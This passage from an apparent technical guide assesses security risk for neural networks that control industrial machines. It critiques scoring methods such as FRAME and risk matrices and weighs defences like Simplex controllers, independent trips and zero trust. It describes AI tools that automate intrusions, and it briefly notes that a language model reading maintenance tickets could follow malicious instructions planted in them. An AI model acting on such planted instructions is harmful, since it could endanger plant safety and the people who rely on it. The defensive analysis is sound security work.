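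One such tool, ARTEX, coordinates several AI agents and lets people with limited technical skill automate much of an intrusion. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI advisory described in IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that campaigns with little human involvement had been targeting critical infrastructure and government organisations since at least October, as Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports.

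These warnings are about ordinary intrusions and are not evidence that attackers have begun to manipulate neural networks' inputs. They are relevant to any branch of an attack tree that starts with a login or an exposed modem. Automation also lets attackers make more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.2% chance of success, going from 10 a year to 100 raises the annual chance of at least one break-in from 2% to 18%.

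### Rating feasibility factor by factor

When assessors lack incident data, they often rate how difficult an attack would be. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, describes several ways to do this. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors, with more points for harder attacks. On the standard's example scale, a total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

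The forwarder's owner can use the method even though the machine is not a road vehicle. The table gives ratings for an attack in which an intruder enters the onboard computer through the modem and feeds the neural network old images of an empty track. The ratings are invented, and those in the last column are for an attack in which an AI tool does much of the work.

| Factor | Scale | By hand | With an AI tool |
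|---|---|---|---|
| Time to develop and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Skill | 0 (layperson) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
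| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built devices) | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | | 27, very low | 11, high |

Thirteen of the 16 points lost come from attack time, because the scale gives 4 points for up to a month and 17 for up to six months. An assessor who is unsure whether an attack would take three weeks or six should therefore calculate both totals.

AI tools affect the other three factors less. An intruder still has to learn the camera's message format, reach the modem while it is connected and obtain any special equipment, although a tool that can work out the format from recorded traffic would lower the knowledge rating too. Each rating should include the date and the tools the assessor had in mind. After the FBI's advisory, a 2024 rating based on an expert needing several months for an ordinary break-in should be reviewed.

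A high rating means that an attack is easy, not that anyone will attempt it. Painting over the forwarder's camera is about as easy as an attack can be, but few people have a reason to do it. The points also cover a single attack, so they do not reflect how many times someone can try.

### How FRAME calculates a score

FRAME, the method by Shapira and colleagues that links attacks to the conditions they require, also gives each attack a score. The system's owner answers 33 questions about the system and one chosen attacker. Eleven are about how severe various kinds of harm would be. Eighteen cover conditions for an attack, such as how easily the attacker could alter the training data or see the network's scores. The last four are about the network and its data. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, so the owner needs to understand the system but not the research on attacks.

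A fixed table lists the conditions and possible harms for 78 variants of attack. A program then works through these steps:

1. It multiplies the answers for the k conditions that an attack needs, F = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ. It does this separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as placing an object in front of a sensor.
2. It rescales the logarithm of F among all the attacks, N = (ln F − lowest) / (highest − lowest), so that N runs from 0 for the least feasible attack to 1 for the most feasible. A tiny constant added to F avoids the logarithm of zero.
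3. It looks up the success rate R of similar attacks in published papers.
4. It multiplies the two to get a likelihood, L = N × R, and combines the digital and physical versions as 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).
5. It combines the severity ratings of the attack's harms into an impact I.
6. It calculates the score S = 10 × L × I, with a maximum of 10.

Suppose three digital attacks on the forwarder have F values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. Their rescaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0. If papers report a 60% success rate for the middle attack and it has no physical version, its likelihood is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If it can cause two harms, rated 0.8 and 0.5, a sensible combined impact is 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.5) = 0.9, and the score is 2.7.

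The formula in the paper leaves out the first "1 −". As printed, it gives an impact of 0.1 and a score of 0.3, and the score falls as the harm grows, so less harmful attacks would rank higher. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes the impact as rising with severity. Anyone who programs FRAME from the paper should correct the formula.

Even with the misprint corrected, rescaling always gives the most feasible attack N = 1, so a lock that made every attack ten times less feasible would leave the top value unchanged. The scores can therefore rank attacks on one system, but they should not be used to compare systems or decide whether one is safe enough. Splitting a condition in two can also make an attack look harder, because the ratings are multiplied. Six conditions rated 0.8 give 0.26, while three give 0.51.

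Another rule gives every white-box attack a score of zero if the attacker sees only the network's decisions and lacks complete knowledge of the model. This is reasonable when the attacker is a seller on a shopping website. It is risky for the forwarder, which carries the model's weights on board, because wrongly assuming that the model is secret would remove all white-box attacks from the list.

### Laboratory success rates

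FRAME's success rates come from papers published since 2010 at selected conferences and journals. GPT-4o extracted the figures, and the researchers checked 50 random records by hand, finding an average accuracy of 0.8. If no paper matches the system being assessed, the program relaxes its criteria step by step and gives the looser matches less weight.

For the pump network, this could mean using results from studies of photographs. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%, and the questionnaire's list of application areas does not include industrial control. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, whereas in practice models are part of larger systems. In the road-sign tests by Wang and colleagues, the published success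 rates were nearly eight times too high for commercial cars.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems. The table lists the highest-scoring attack on each system and the mark out of ten that experts gave the whole ranking.

| System | Chosen attacker | Highest-scoring attack | Score | Experts' mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of product reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 9 |
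| Malware filter for email | Outsider who sends emails | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 9 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Group of infected devices | Backdoor through poisoned data | 7.0 | 10 |
| Ranking of product images | Seller | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 8 |
| Control of a satellite's beams | Group of infected devices | Evasion by trial and error | 7.389 | 10 |
| Relevance of search results | Seller | Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 8 |

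The average mark was 9, and the people who worked on the systems also agreed with the priorities. But the three experts discussed each case together after seeing FRAME's ranking, so their marks are not independent of the ranking or of each other. Accepting a plausible list is easier than producing it, so in a stronger test, each expert would have ranked the attacks before seeing FRAME's results. None of the six systems runs industrial equipment, and none of the trials compared the scores with later incidents.

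The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may reveal an attacker who sends many. On a plant network, this question could matter more than several of the existing ones.

FRAME can also recalculate scores after a defence, but its formula counts an attack's success rate twice. It multiplies the old score, which already includes the original success rate, by the success rate after the network has been retrained to resist attacks. An attack that scored 6.0 and succeeds 30% of the time after retraining gets a new score of 1.8. If it originally succeeded 40% of the time, the new score should be 6.0 × 0.3/0.4 = 4.5. Even if retraining left the success rate at 40%, the formula would reduce the score to 2.4.

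### A regression on 243 rules

Kozlov and Noga estimate one overall risk level for a network that faces several attacks. Their example is an image-recognition network facing five attacks. Three use gradients: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the iterative gradient sign method (IGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM). The fourth, the zero-query attack (ZQA), transfers from other models. The fifth uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce fakes and another learns to detect them.

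For each attack, the method defines low, medium and high threat ranges on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges overlap, which is the "fuzzy" part of the method. An FGSM threat of 0.22, for example, falls in both the low and medium ranges. For the calculation, the method replaces each range with a single number, such as 0.12, 0.33 and 0.7 for FGSM.

Five attacks with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A rule assigns each combination one of four risk levels, with values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Kozlov and Noga then use regression to find the weighted sum of the five threats that best reproduces these values:

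R = a + m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + m₃u₃ + m₄u₄ + m₅u₅.

Here R is the risk and each u is a threat level. The weights are converted into standardized coefficients, which can be compared because they adjust for the different spread of each input. The reported R², the share of the variation in risk that the equation explains, is 0.802.

Readers can check these results against each other. If every combination of the five threat levels occurs exactly once, the levels are uncorrelated, so R² must equal the sum of the squared standardized coefficients.

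| Attack | Standardized coefficient | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.2069 | 0.0428 |
| IGSM | 0.2776 | 0.0771 |
| BIM | 0.3403 | 0.1158 |
| ZQA | 0.2491 | 0.0621 |
| GAN | 0.3880 | 0.1505 |
| Sum | | 0.4483 |

The sum is 0.45, not 0.80. The rows that Kozlov and Noga print are consistent with a list that contains each combination once. Row 155, for example, has the levels medium, high, high, low and medium, the combination expected at that position in such a list. Either some of the reported figures are wrong or the calculation used different data.

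The correct R² matters because a value of 0.45 would have failed Kozlov and Noga's own check. In *Applying Fuzzy Logic and Regression Analysis to Determine Information Security Risk* (2024), they say that if R² is below 0.6, the weakest factors should be replaced and the work repeated until R² is at least 0.8. Even a genuine 0.8 would be weak evidence that the method works, because the procedure continues until R² reaches 0.8 or stops improving.

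Even a high R² would show only that a weighted sum approximates the rules well. The rules come from people's judgement, and the regression uses no data from incidents or attack tests. The equation's ranking of GAN as the most dangerous attack is therefore a summary of what was already in the rules. The general version of the method can be even more circular, because it allows experts to fill in the table from average influence coefficients, which the regression then largely recovers.

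The iterated gradient attack is listed twice, as IGSM and BIM, and the two entries account for 43% of the sum of squares, which gives one attack a large share of the total risk.

The third rule has more serious consequences for safety, because it gives a network with one high threat and four low ones an "acceptable" risk, even though an attacker needs only one route that works. If the patterned jacket reliably hides a person from the forwarder, the difficulty of the other four attacks does not protect that person. An attack tree handles this correctly by joining alternative routes with OR, whereas a weighted sum lets four good defences offset the lack of a fifth. The method can still help a group of experts write down their judgements and find contradictions, as long as nobody reads the result as a measured risk.

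### Where risk matrices go wrong

The most familiar way to combine likelihood and harm is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, harm on the other and a rating in each cell. ISO/SAE 21434 allows one for combining feasibility with impact. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that they can mislead even when everyone fills them in honestly.

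In a small risk matrix, for example, a frequency might count as high if it is at least 0.1 a year, and a loss if it is at least $1 million. The risk is then low if neither is high, medium if one is, and high if both are.

| Event | Frequency per year | Loss | Matrix rating | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder disables a fleet of forwarders | 0.09 | $900,000 | Low | $81,000 |
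| Vandal damages one camera | 0.11 | $50,000 | Medium | $5,500 |

The matrix ranks the vandal above the intruder, although the intruder causes almost 15 times as much loss on average. Moving the boundaries would correct this pair but misrank others. Cox found that the problem is worst when frequent events do little harm and rare ones do a lot, and that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Critical systems often have such risks.

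Cox also objected that matrices separate risks too coarsely. A cell that covers a tenfold range of frequency and a tenfold range of loss can contain two risks that differ a hundredfold. The categories are partly subjective. If an attack is usually harmless but occasionally kills someone, one assessor may call the harm moderate and another catastrophic. The owner cannot decide how to spend a limited budget from a rating alone, because it does not include the cost of a measure or how much risk the measure removes.

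A risk matrix is still a quick way to sort a long list of risks in a meeting. Assessors can reduce its errors by writing down the numerical range each word stands for and calculating the average loss for any risk near a boundary.

### Frequencies and losses with stated uncertainty

The alternative is to estimate how often an event happens and how much it costs, with a range for each. Suppose experts think an intruder will disable the forwarder fleet 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years. They are 90% sure the frequency is between 0.004 and 0.1 times a year. Their middle estimate of the loss is $500,000, with a 90% range from $100,000 to $2.5 million.

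Each range extends by a factor of five in both directions. If the two errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the factor for the product is

5^√2 ≈ 9.7.

The median estimate of the yearly loss is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000, with a 90% range of about $1,000 to $97,000. The average is higher, about $26,000, because the rare bad cases are so expensive. Injuries need a separate calculation, in injuries per year, because an accident that kills a worker could otherwise rank below one that only breaks an engine but costs more.

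A range this wide can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a measure costs $5,000 a year and halves the frequency of such intrusions. With an average loss of about $807,000 per intrusion, the measure pays for itself if intrusions would otherwise happen more than once in about 80 years. The experts then only have to judge whether the true frequency is above that figure.

Raff and colleagues use the same approach to decide whether a company should train a network to resist manipulated inputs, which usually makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Let A be the ordinary network's accuracy, z the accuracy lost and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary network, while the resistant one handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all errors cost the same, resistance is worthwhile when

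pA > z.

With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs under attack, the company should accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. The paper concludes that most companies should not build such networks.

That conclusion is much weaker where an attack can injure someone. Suppose resistance lowers accuracy from 81.6% to 73.1%, a loss of 8.5 points like the average in Bunzel's comparison, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. The full cost equation from Raff and colleagues then favours resistance if an error under attack costs more than about 1,160 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio would be extreme for a spam filter. But if the forwarder brakes for a stump, the error may cost a few dollars, and driving into a person costs far more than 1,160 times that. The real threshold would be higher, because resistant networks also fail under attack. Raff and colleagues also based their attack rates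 on their own judgement, including a near-zero rate for poisoning.

A risk matrix depends on the same guess about frequency as these calculations do, but calling the frequency "low" makes the guess harder to challenge. Two people can agree on the word while one means once in 15 years and the other once in 500. The usual objection to the calculations is that they suggest false precision. That is fair when an assessor reports "$26,000 a year" without a range, since managers will remember the figure and forget that it began as a guess.

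The criticism applies more strongly to deliberate attacks, because their frequency can change when attackers get a new tool or the owner installs a new defence. Experts who estimated the break-in rate in early 2026 may have given an honest range and still missed the effect of ARTEX a few months later. A wider range helps only if they can imagine what might change. When the harm includes deaths and frequency estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, assessors can leave frequency out, assume the attack succeeds, and ask what would then prevent the harm.

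## Security measures and the risk each one leaves

Some security measures make an attack on a neural network less likely to succeed, while others limit the harm if it succeeds. Every measure has drawbacks and leaves some attacks possible. The risk that remains with all the measures in place is called the residual risk, which the owner must either reduce further or accept.

### Training a network to withstand attacks

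Adversarial training is the usual defence against evasion attacks. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average penalty on the recorded inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average penalty on the most harmful altered version of each input:

choose w to minimise the average of max L(x + δ), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

For each batch of records, adversarial training first runs an evasion attack to find harmful changes δ, then adjusts the weights w so that the model gives the right answers despite them. If the attack takes ten steps, each adjustment needs 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

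The method also makes networks less accurate on ordinary inputs, and part of that loss is unavoidable. Suppose a healthy pump vibrates 1.7 standard deviations above normal, a failing one vibrates 2.0 above, and an attacker can shift the reading by 0.2. A reading of 1.85 could then come from either pump, so no network that relies on vibration alone can classify both correctly. Engineers who want to catch every failing pump have to accept a false alarm on the healthy one. In Bunzel's comparison, networks lost an average of 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on large photographs.

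Adversarial training, like a robustness proof, does not cover larger or different changes, such as the patterned jacket or readings copied from a healthy pump.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists adversarial training as one of several ways to make networks more robust. It also suggests training a simpler network on a larger one's outputs, partly because this offers "gradient masking protection". Adaptive attacks can get around that protection, so owners should not rely on it.

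### Checking data, files and queries

Checks on the origin of data make poisoning harder. The computer that collects the pump's readings can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and store it where people who can edit the historian cannot reach it. Engineers compare the codes before retraining. The comparison takes some storage and time, and it catches an intruder who edits old records. It does not catch the slow sensor manipulation that Kravchik and colleagues studied, because those readings were already false when the historian received them. A labelling contractor with a valid account can also get past the check. Engineers can reduce both risks by testing every retrained network on a fixed set of past breakdowns that no one person can change.

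The technical report suggests removing backdoors by pruning, which means deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. In the backdoored pump network, engineers would notice that the valve's status code is 0 in all ordinary records and delete that input, but they would also lose any real warning the code could give. Pruning fails if the backdoor uses neurons that the network also needs for normal work.

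A signed model file protects the weights in storage and on the way to the machine. The forwarder's manufacturer calculates the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and the forwarder refuses any file whose signature does not match. The manufacturer has to guard the key and replace it if someone steals it. The signature does not help if the network was poisoned before signing, or if a bit flips after the computer loads the weights. The forwarder should also check the version number, or an attacker could reinstall an old network with a known weakness and a valid signature.

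Query limits slow attackers who copy a network or search for harmful inputs by trial and error. At 1,000 queries a day, a million queries take almost three years, though an attacker with ten accounts needs only 100 days. Such a limit is useless for a single unit like the pump's, because an attacker needs only about 50 queries even if the owner hides the score and shows only the warning. Hiding the score also deprives operators of information that could help them judge how urgent the warning is. Neither measure stops someone who rents an identical machine or steals the weights.

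### Checks based on physics

Engineers can compare sensor readings with physical laws that an attacker cannot change. The water level h in a tank with floor area A follows

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / A.

If the surface area is 100 square metres, the inflow is 200 cubic metres an hour and the outflow is 140, the level should rise by 60 centimetres an hour. If the level reading does not change, at least one of the inflow, outflow and level sensors is wrong.

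The check needs a tolerance because the sensors are not exact. If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, the expected rise can be wrong by 6.8 centimetres an hour. An attacker who shifts the level reading by 6 centimetres an hour stays within that tolerance, and after ten hours the reading is off by 60 centimetres. A worker who measures the tank by hand once a shift would catch this. An attacker who controls all three sensors can make their readings agree, so at least one sensor should report through a separate cable.

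*Secure Safety Filter* (2025), on flight control, describes a more general check that assumes up to s sensors are false and works out every state of the machine that fits the remaining ones. It works only if the remaining sensors would still determine the state after any s of them were also removed. The number of combinations the computer must examine also grows quickly, from five with five sensors and one false to about 1.7 million with the 82 sensors of the WADI testbed and four false.

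### Limits on what the network can do

Output limits work whether a wrong command comes from an attack, drift or a broken chip. The forwarder's controller could enforce a speed limit that depends on the clear distance ahead. With half a second for processing and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the speed v has to satisfy

0.5v + v²/2 ≤ d,

where d is the clear distance in metres. The machine may travel at 3 metres per second if the next 6 metres are clear, but at only 1 metre per second if it can be sure of just 1 metre. The cost is slower work in fog and on bends. The limit fails if an attack hides a person from whatever measures d.

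A fixed limit is simpler but often unsuitable for machines with inertia, since a command that is safe at low speed may be dangerous at high speed. According to the technical report, if the limits are too tight, the network only imitates the limiter, and the owner gains nothing from the network. A safety filter is more flexible and changes each command only as much as safety requires. But filters can "chatter", or switch rapidly back and forth near the limit, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

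### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets a network control a machine as long as a simpler controller could still return the machine to safety. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, a safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller does not have to match the network's performance. It may only be able to stop the machine, which makes it much easier to verify.

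The monitor has to switch early enough. Suppose a network controls the inlet valve of a tank that overflows at 5 metres. The level can rise by 5 centimetres a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, and the valve takes four minutes to close. After the level passes the switching point, it can rise by 5 centimetres before the next check and another 10 while the valve closes. The monitor therefore has to switch at 4.85 metres or lower. It should return control to the network only at a clearly lower level, such as 4.6 metres, because frequent switching between two controllers can make a system unstable.

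For more complicated machines, engineers calculate the set of states from which the safe controller can recover. Nesti and colleagues did this for an inverted pendulum and used simpler limits on speed and distance for a small rover. In both cases, switching to the safe controller protected the machine from the learned controller's faults. These are small laboratory systems, and engineers have to design a new switching rule for each machine.

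Simplex also depends on parts that an attacker can reach. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a crash of the operating system can disable the safe controller and the monitor too. Nesti and colleagues isolate the two controllers from each other on the same chip. *S3A* (2012) moves the safe controller and the monitor to a separate chip to protect them from malware on the main processor. Neither arrangement helps if the monitor receives false readings. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) lists sensor spoofing and timing faults among the problems Simplex does not address. For example, if an intruder holds the tank's level reading at 4 metres, the monitor never switches to the safe controller.

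### Why two networks can fail together

Engineers often protect against failure by installing two channels, either of which can stop the machine. If each fails on 1% of demands and they fail independently, both fail on 0.01% of them. But some causes, such as a power cut or the same gap in the training data, affect both. The common-cause model uses β for the share of a channel's failures that also hit the other channel:

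probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, shared failures contribute 0.001 and independent ones 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, 11 times the figure for fully independent channels. Even a small β therefore removes most of the benefit of a second channel.

The technical report recommends using different teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors for each channel. This can lower β in ordinary use, though it may nearly double the cost of development. It gives much less protection against an attacker, who can build substitutes for both networks and discard every altered input that fools only one. The attacker then causes only shared failures, so β approaches 1.

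The value of p also changes, because it is now the failure rate on inputs prepared by an attacker instead of ordinary ones. If each network fails on 60% of those inputs, both fail 35% of the time with β = 0.1 and 60% of the time with β = 1, where the second network adds no protection. Assessors should therefore use one β for accidents and another for attacks, and test whether attacks on one network transfer to the other.

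### Three uses of AI, and the independent trip

The scope of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes three ways AI can be involved in safety. A network can perform a safety function, for example by stopping the pump when the pressure climbs. A conventional safety function can protect equipment that a network controls. Engineers can also use AI to design and develop a safety function. The report then divides these uses into levels, which the table applies to the waterworks.

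| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network stops the pump at high pressure |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network looks for faults in the safety controller |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development; in B1, the resulting function can decide automatically | A network helps engineers choose the trip pressure |
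| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network's pump control changes how often the pressure switch has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer predicts bearing wear |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety standards, while class II needs additional methods. According to the report, class III had no known adequate methods in 2024, and deep learning models will probably fall mostly into class II or III. At level D the class does not matter, because ordinary safety methods apply to the whole system. This gives owners a good reason to keep a network at that level.

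An independent trip is a simple protective device, separate from the network, that forces the process into a safe state. One example is a pressure switch that cuts a pump's power. Suppose the network fails to stop the pump on 1% of demands, and the switch, which a mechanic tests every year, fails on 0.5%.

| Protection | Fails in ordinary use | Fails when an attacker controls the networks' answers |
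|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.01 | 1 |
| Two networks, β = 0.1 in ordinary use | 0.0011 | 1 |
| One network and a pressure switch | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The pressure-switch trip reduces the risk most because its failure rate does not depend on the network, so an attack on the network does not affect it. Better training or a second network may still fail against an unforeseen attack.

A trip's protection depends on how well it is separated from everything else. Trisis was malware made to attack programmable safety controllers, and CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance from five US government bodies, lists it among past threats to industrial systems. A mechanical switch has no software to infect, but a worker can bypass it during maintenance and forget to reconnect it. An attacker may also set off the trip to cut the water supply, so the town needs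 a standby pump or a full tank.

Some dangers are also hard to measure with a simple device. No device as simple as a pressure switch that detects 10 bar can distinguish a person from a tree stump. A bumper could stop the forwarder on contact, but if it compresses by half a metre, the machine could travel at no more than 1 metre per second, half its usual speed.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies this approach to ships that take on hydrogen fuel. Its models estimate the size of a leak and forecast where the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. An independent, conventional emergency shutdown still closes the valves when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air.

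Flehmig and colleagues place their system at level D, but level C seems closer. The system is meant to make emergency shutdowns less frequent, and the technical report's example of level C is a change in the demand on a safety system. In their design, the forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings, so a sensor that reads too low could disable both, even though the shutdown contains no AI.

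### Separating the plant's networks

Measures in the rest of the plant make it harder for an attacker to reach the neural network, its data and the trip. The table lists four that CISA recommends in its zero-trust guidance, with their main drawbacks and gaps.

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation with firewalls | An intruder in the office network who tries to reach the controllers | Staff have to maintain a rule for every permitted connection | A wrong rule, an infected USB stick or a forgotten modem |
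| Data diode, hardware that passes data in one direction only | Commands sent into the plant through the export link | Corrections and new weights need another route | False readings that leave the plant and poison the next training run |
| Jump host, a guarded computer through which all remote users must pass | A direct connection from a contractor's laptop to an old controller | One more computer to patch and monitor | An attacker who takes over an authorised session |
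| Signed messages | Commands or readings that someone alters on the way | Newer equipment, or a gateway in front of the old | A sensor that someone manipulates before it signs |

One-way export also limits a neural network to giving advice, which reduces the harm it can do. If the neural network that monitors the pump runs in an office and receives its readings through a data diode, it cannot send a command back to the pump. An operator has to read the warning on a separate screen and act on it.

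Signing usually matters more than encryption inside a plant, because a false pressure reading is more dangerous than one an outsider can read. CISA adds that an expired certificate doesn't have to stop operations if the messages remain readable. If they are encrypted, an expired certificate could leave operators without any readings.

### Zero trust on old equipment

Under zero trust, no user or device gets access just because it is inside the network. Each must prove its identity and receives only the access it needs. This limits what an intruder can do with one stolen password.

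Many controllers in waterworks are decades old and cannot check passwords or signatures. Even a routine network scan can take an old device offline. CISA therefore recommends putting the checks around such equipment, for example at the jump host, and monitoring its traffic from outside. The old controller still executes any command that reaches it, so the residual risk depends on how well those outer checks work. CISA also recommends emergency accounts that let operators in when the normal checks fail, with short lifetimes and strict logging because an attacker could use the same accounts.

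Older equipment may also be unable to support the controls in other American guidance. The Pentagon's November 2025 list contains 105 zero-trust activities and outcomes for operational technology (OT), 84 of them minimum requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*. The National Security Agency published its own guidance on 8 October 2026, and MeriTalk reports that it also acknowledges this problem with controls common in office networks. The agency counts AI in OT as a new attack surface, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

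Automatic responses that are safe in an office can be dangerous in operational technology (OT). Office security software can disconnect a suspicious computer at once. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports that Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate warned at an event in December 2026 that in OT, such a response might interrupt a base's clean water supply. Another speaker suggested running new access gateways in monitoring mode first and tightening the rules gradually. Both speakers work for companies that sell such products, though their advice would not speed up sales.

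### The December 2025 guidance

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. Owners who choose AI should test it away from the running plant, then on realistic equipment, and only then in production. They should also have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

The agencies illustrate this with their fictional company that wants to predict generator failures. The operations team, the repair staff and the equipment's owners all help make the decision. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and has to process large amounts of data almost in real time. The company encrypts the data, logs access to them and limits the transfer to 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and each alarm must include enough context for someone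 to act on it. The company wants less downtime, lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness.

The example lists only one risk, that the company could replace equipment too early. It leaves out the opposite error, in which the network misses a failing generator and staff skip an inspection because they trust the network. That error could do far more harm, so an owner who copies the example should add this risk and a limit on missed failures.

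For a similar maintenance system, the agencies recommend read-only access to plant data. A separate statistical check looks for unusual predictions, and a log records every input and output with its time. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. Specialists should regularly try to break the system.

Plant owners should ask suppliers where an AI model runs, whether it works without a permanent internet connection, and how to switch off its features. The contract should require suppliers to report any sign that the model can give improper advice and state whether suppliers may train models on the plant's data.

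The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but even a more accurate model might follow malicious instructions in the maintenance tickets it reads, and nobody can prove that it will ignore such instructions in every possible text. Language models can still draft work orders or search manuals, provided that a person checks the result and an independent trip protects the process.

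### Operators, alarms and drift

Manual control is the last resort if a network fails, and it works only if operators still know how to run the plant. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose these skills, though they do not estimate how quickly. They suggest training staff to check the network's answers against other sensors or their own senses, for example by listening to the pump. A waterworks could also run by hand for one shift every three months. This takes staff time and reduces efficiency somewhat, but it may reveal faults in the manual equipment, such as a valve that no longer turns.

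Too many false alarms weaken this protection. The pumps break down about twice a year, so for half of its warnings to be right, the network can raise only two false warnings a year, or about one per 263,000 readings. Engineers can require three high scores in a row before a warning appears. This removes isolated errors but delays real warnings by two minutes, and it does not help when a sensor keeps giving wrong readings.

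The agencies also recommend setting thresholds in advance for a return to non-AI systems. Missed failures reveal drift too slowly, so engineers can base the threshold on unfamiliar readings, using D², which measures how unusual a combination of readings is. If one normal reading in 1,000 exceeds the D² limit, they should expect one or two a day. The plant might return to a fixed vibration alarm after ten such readings in a day. An attacker could trigger that change deliberately, so the fixed alarm has to be safe on its own.

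### Incidents and new assessments

An incident plan should state who may disconnect or stop which equipment, because there may be no time to ask for permission. In CISA's examples, the owner may shut the plant down and accept the financial loss if an intruder has reached the network of the safety systems, but the plant can probably keep running if the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering computer. CISA recommends reviewing the plan at least every quarter and testing it at least once a year.

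Engineers at a plant that uses a neural network should also keep a trusted copy of the weights, the preprocessing code and the warning threshold, since restoring only one of them can produce wrong scores. If the network suddenly becomes inaccurate, they should save the contents of its memory before reloading it, because reloading removes any evidence of flipped bits.

The owner should also agree in advance which events require a new assessment. For the pump, these could include:

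- new weights, preprocessing code or a different warning threshold;
- a replaced sensor, impeller or power supply;
- a pressure trip that the network did not predict;
- a supplier's report of a fault in the model;
- a new attack that works through one of the pump's inputs.

### The case for more automation

Caution about automation also has drawbacks, and supporters of automation can point to tasks that people and conventional equipment do badly. Existing hydrogen sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed physical simulation of a leak takes hours. Flehmig and colleagues' models produce a forecast within seconds, which could give operators time to prevent an expensive emergency shutdown. However, they tested the models on gas releases in a rectangular channel and have not yet shown the same benefit on a ship.

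People are also an unreliable part of many safety functions. The operator's mistakes account for almost all of the 0.101 probability that nobody deals properly with a failing bearing. If the network switched to the standby pump automatically, that probability could fall to about 0.001, as long as the standby pump works. A driverless forwarder also removes the driver from a dangerous workplace. Attackers who use automated tools can move faster than a person can respond.

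The same automation makes false alarms and attacks more serious. It would turn each of the pump network's roughly 500 false warnings a year into an unnecessary switch, and an intruder who controlled the network's score could cause many more. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise limiting how much AI actively controls OT without a person in the loop.

Automation is easiest to justify where a wrong action does little harm and is easy to reverse. The waterworks could let the network start the standby pump but not stop the main one. A false warning would then waste some electricity and cause some wear, provided that the pressure switch can stop both pumps. If the network missed a breakdown, a separate low-pressure switch could still start the standby pump.

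## Brain–computer interfaces and implanted stimulators

Switching off a brain implant may bring back the seizures it was preventing or leave its user unable to speak, whereas a waterworks can usually stop a pump safely. Security for implants therefore has to keep them working as well as block dangerous commands.

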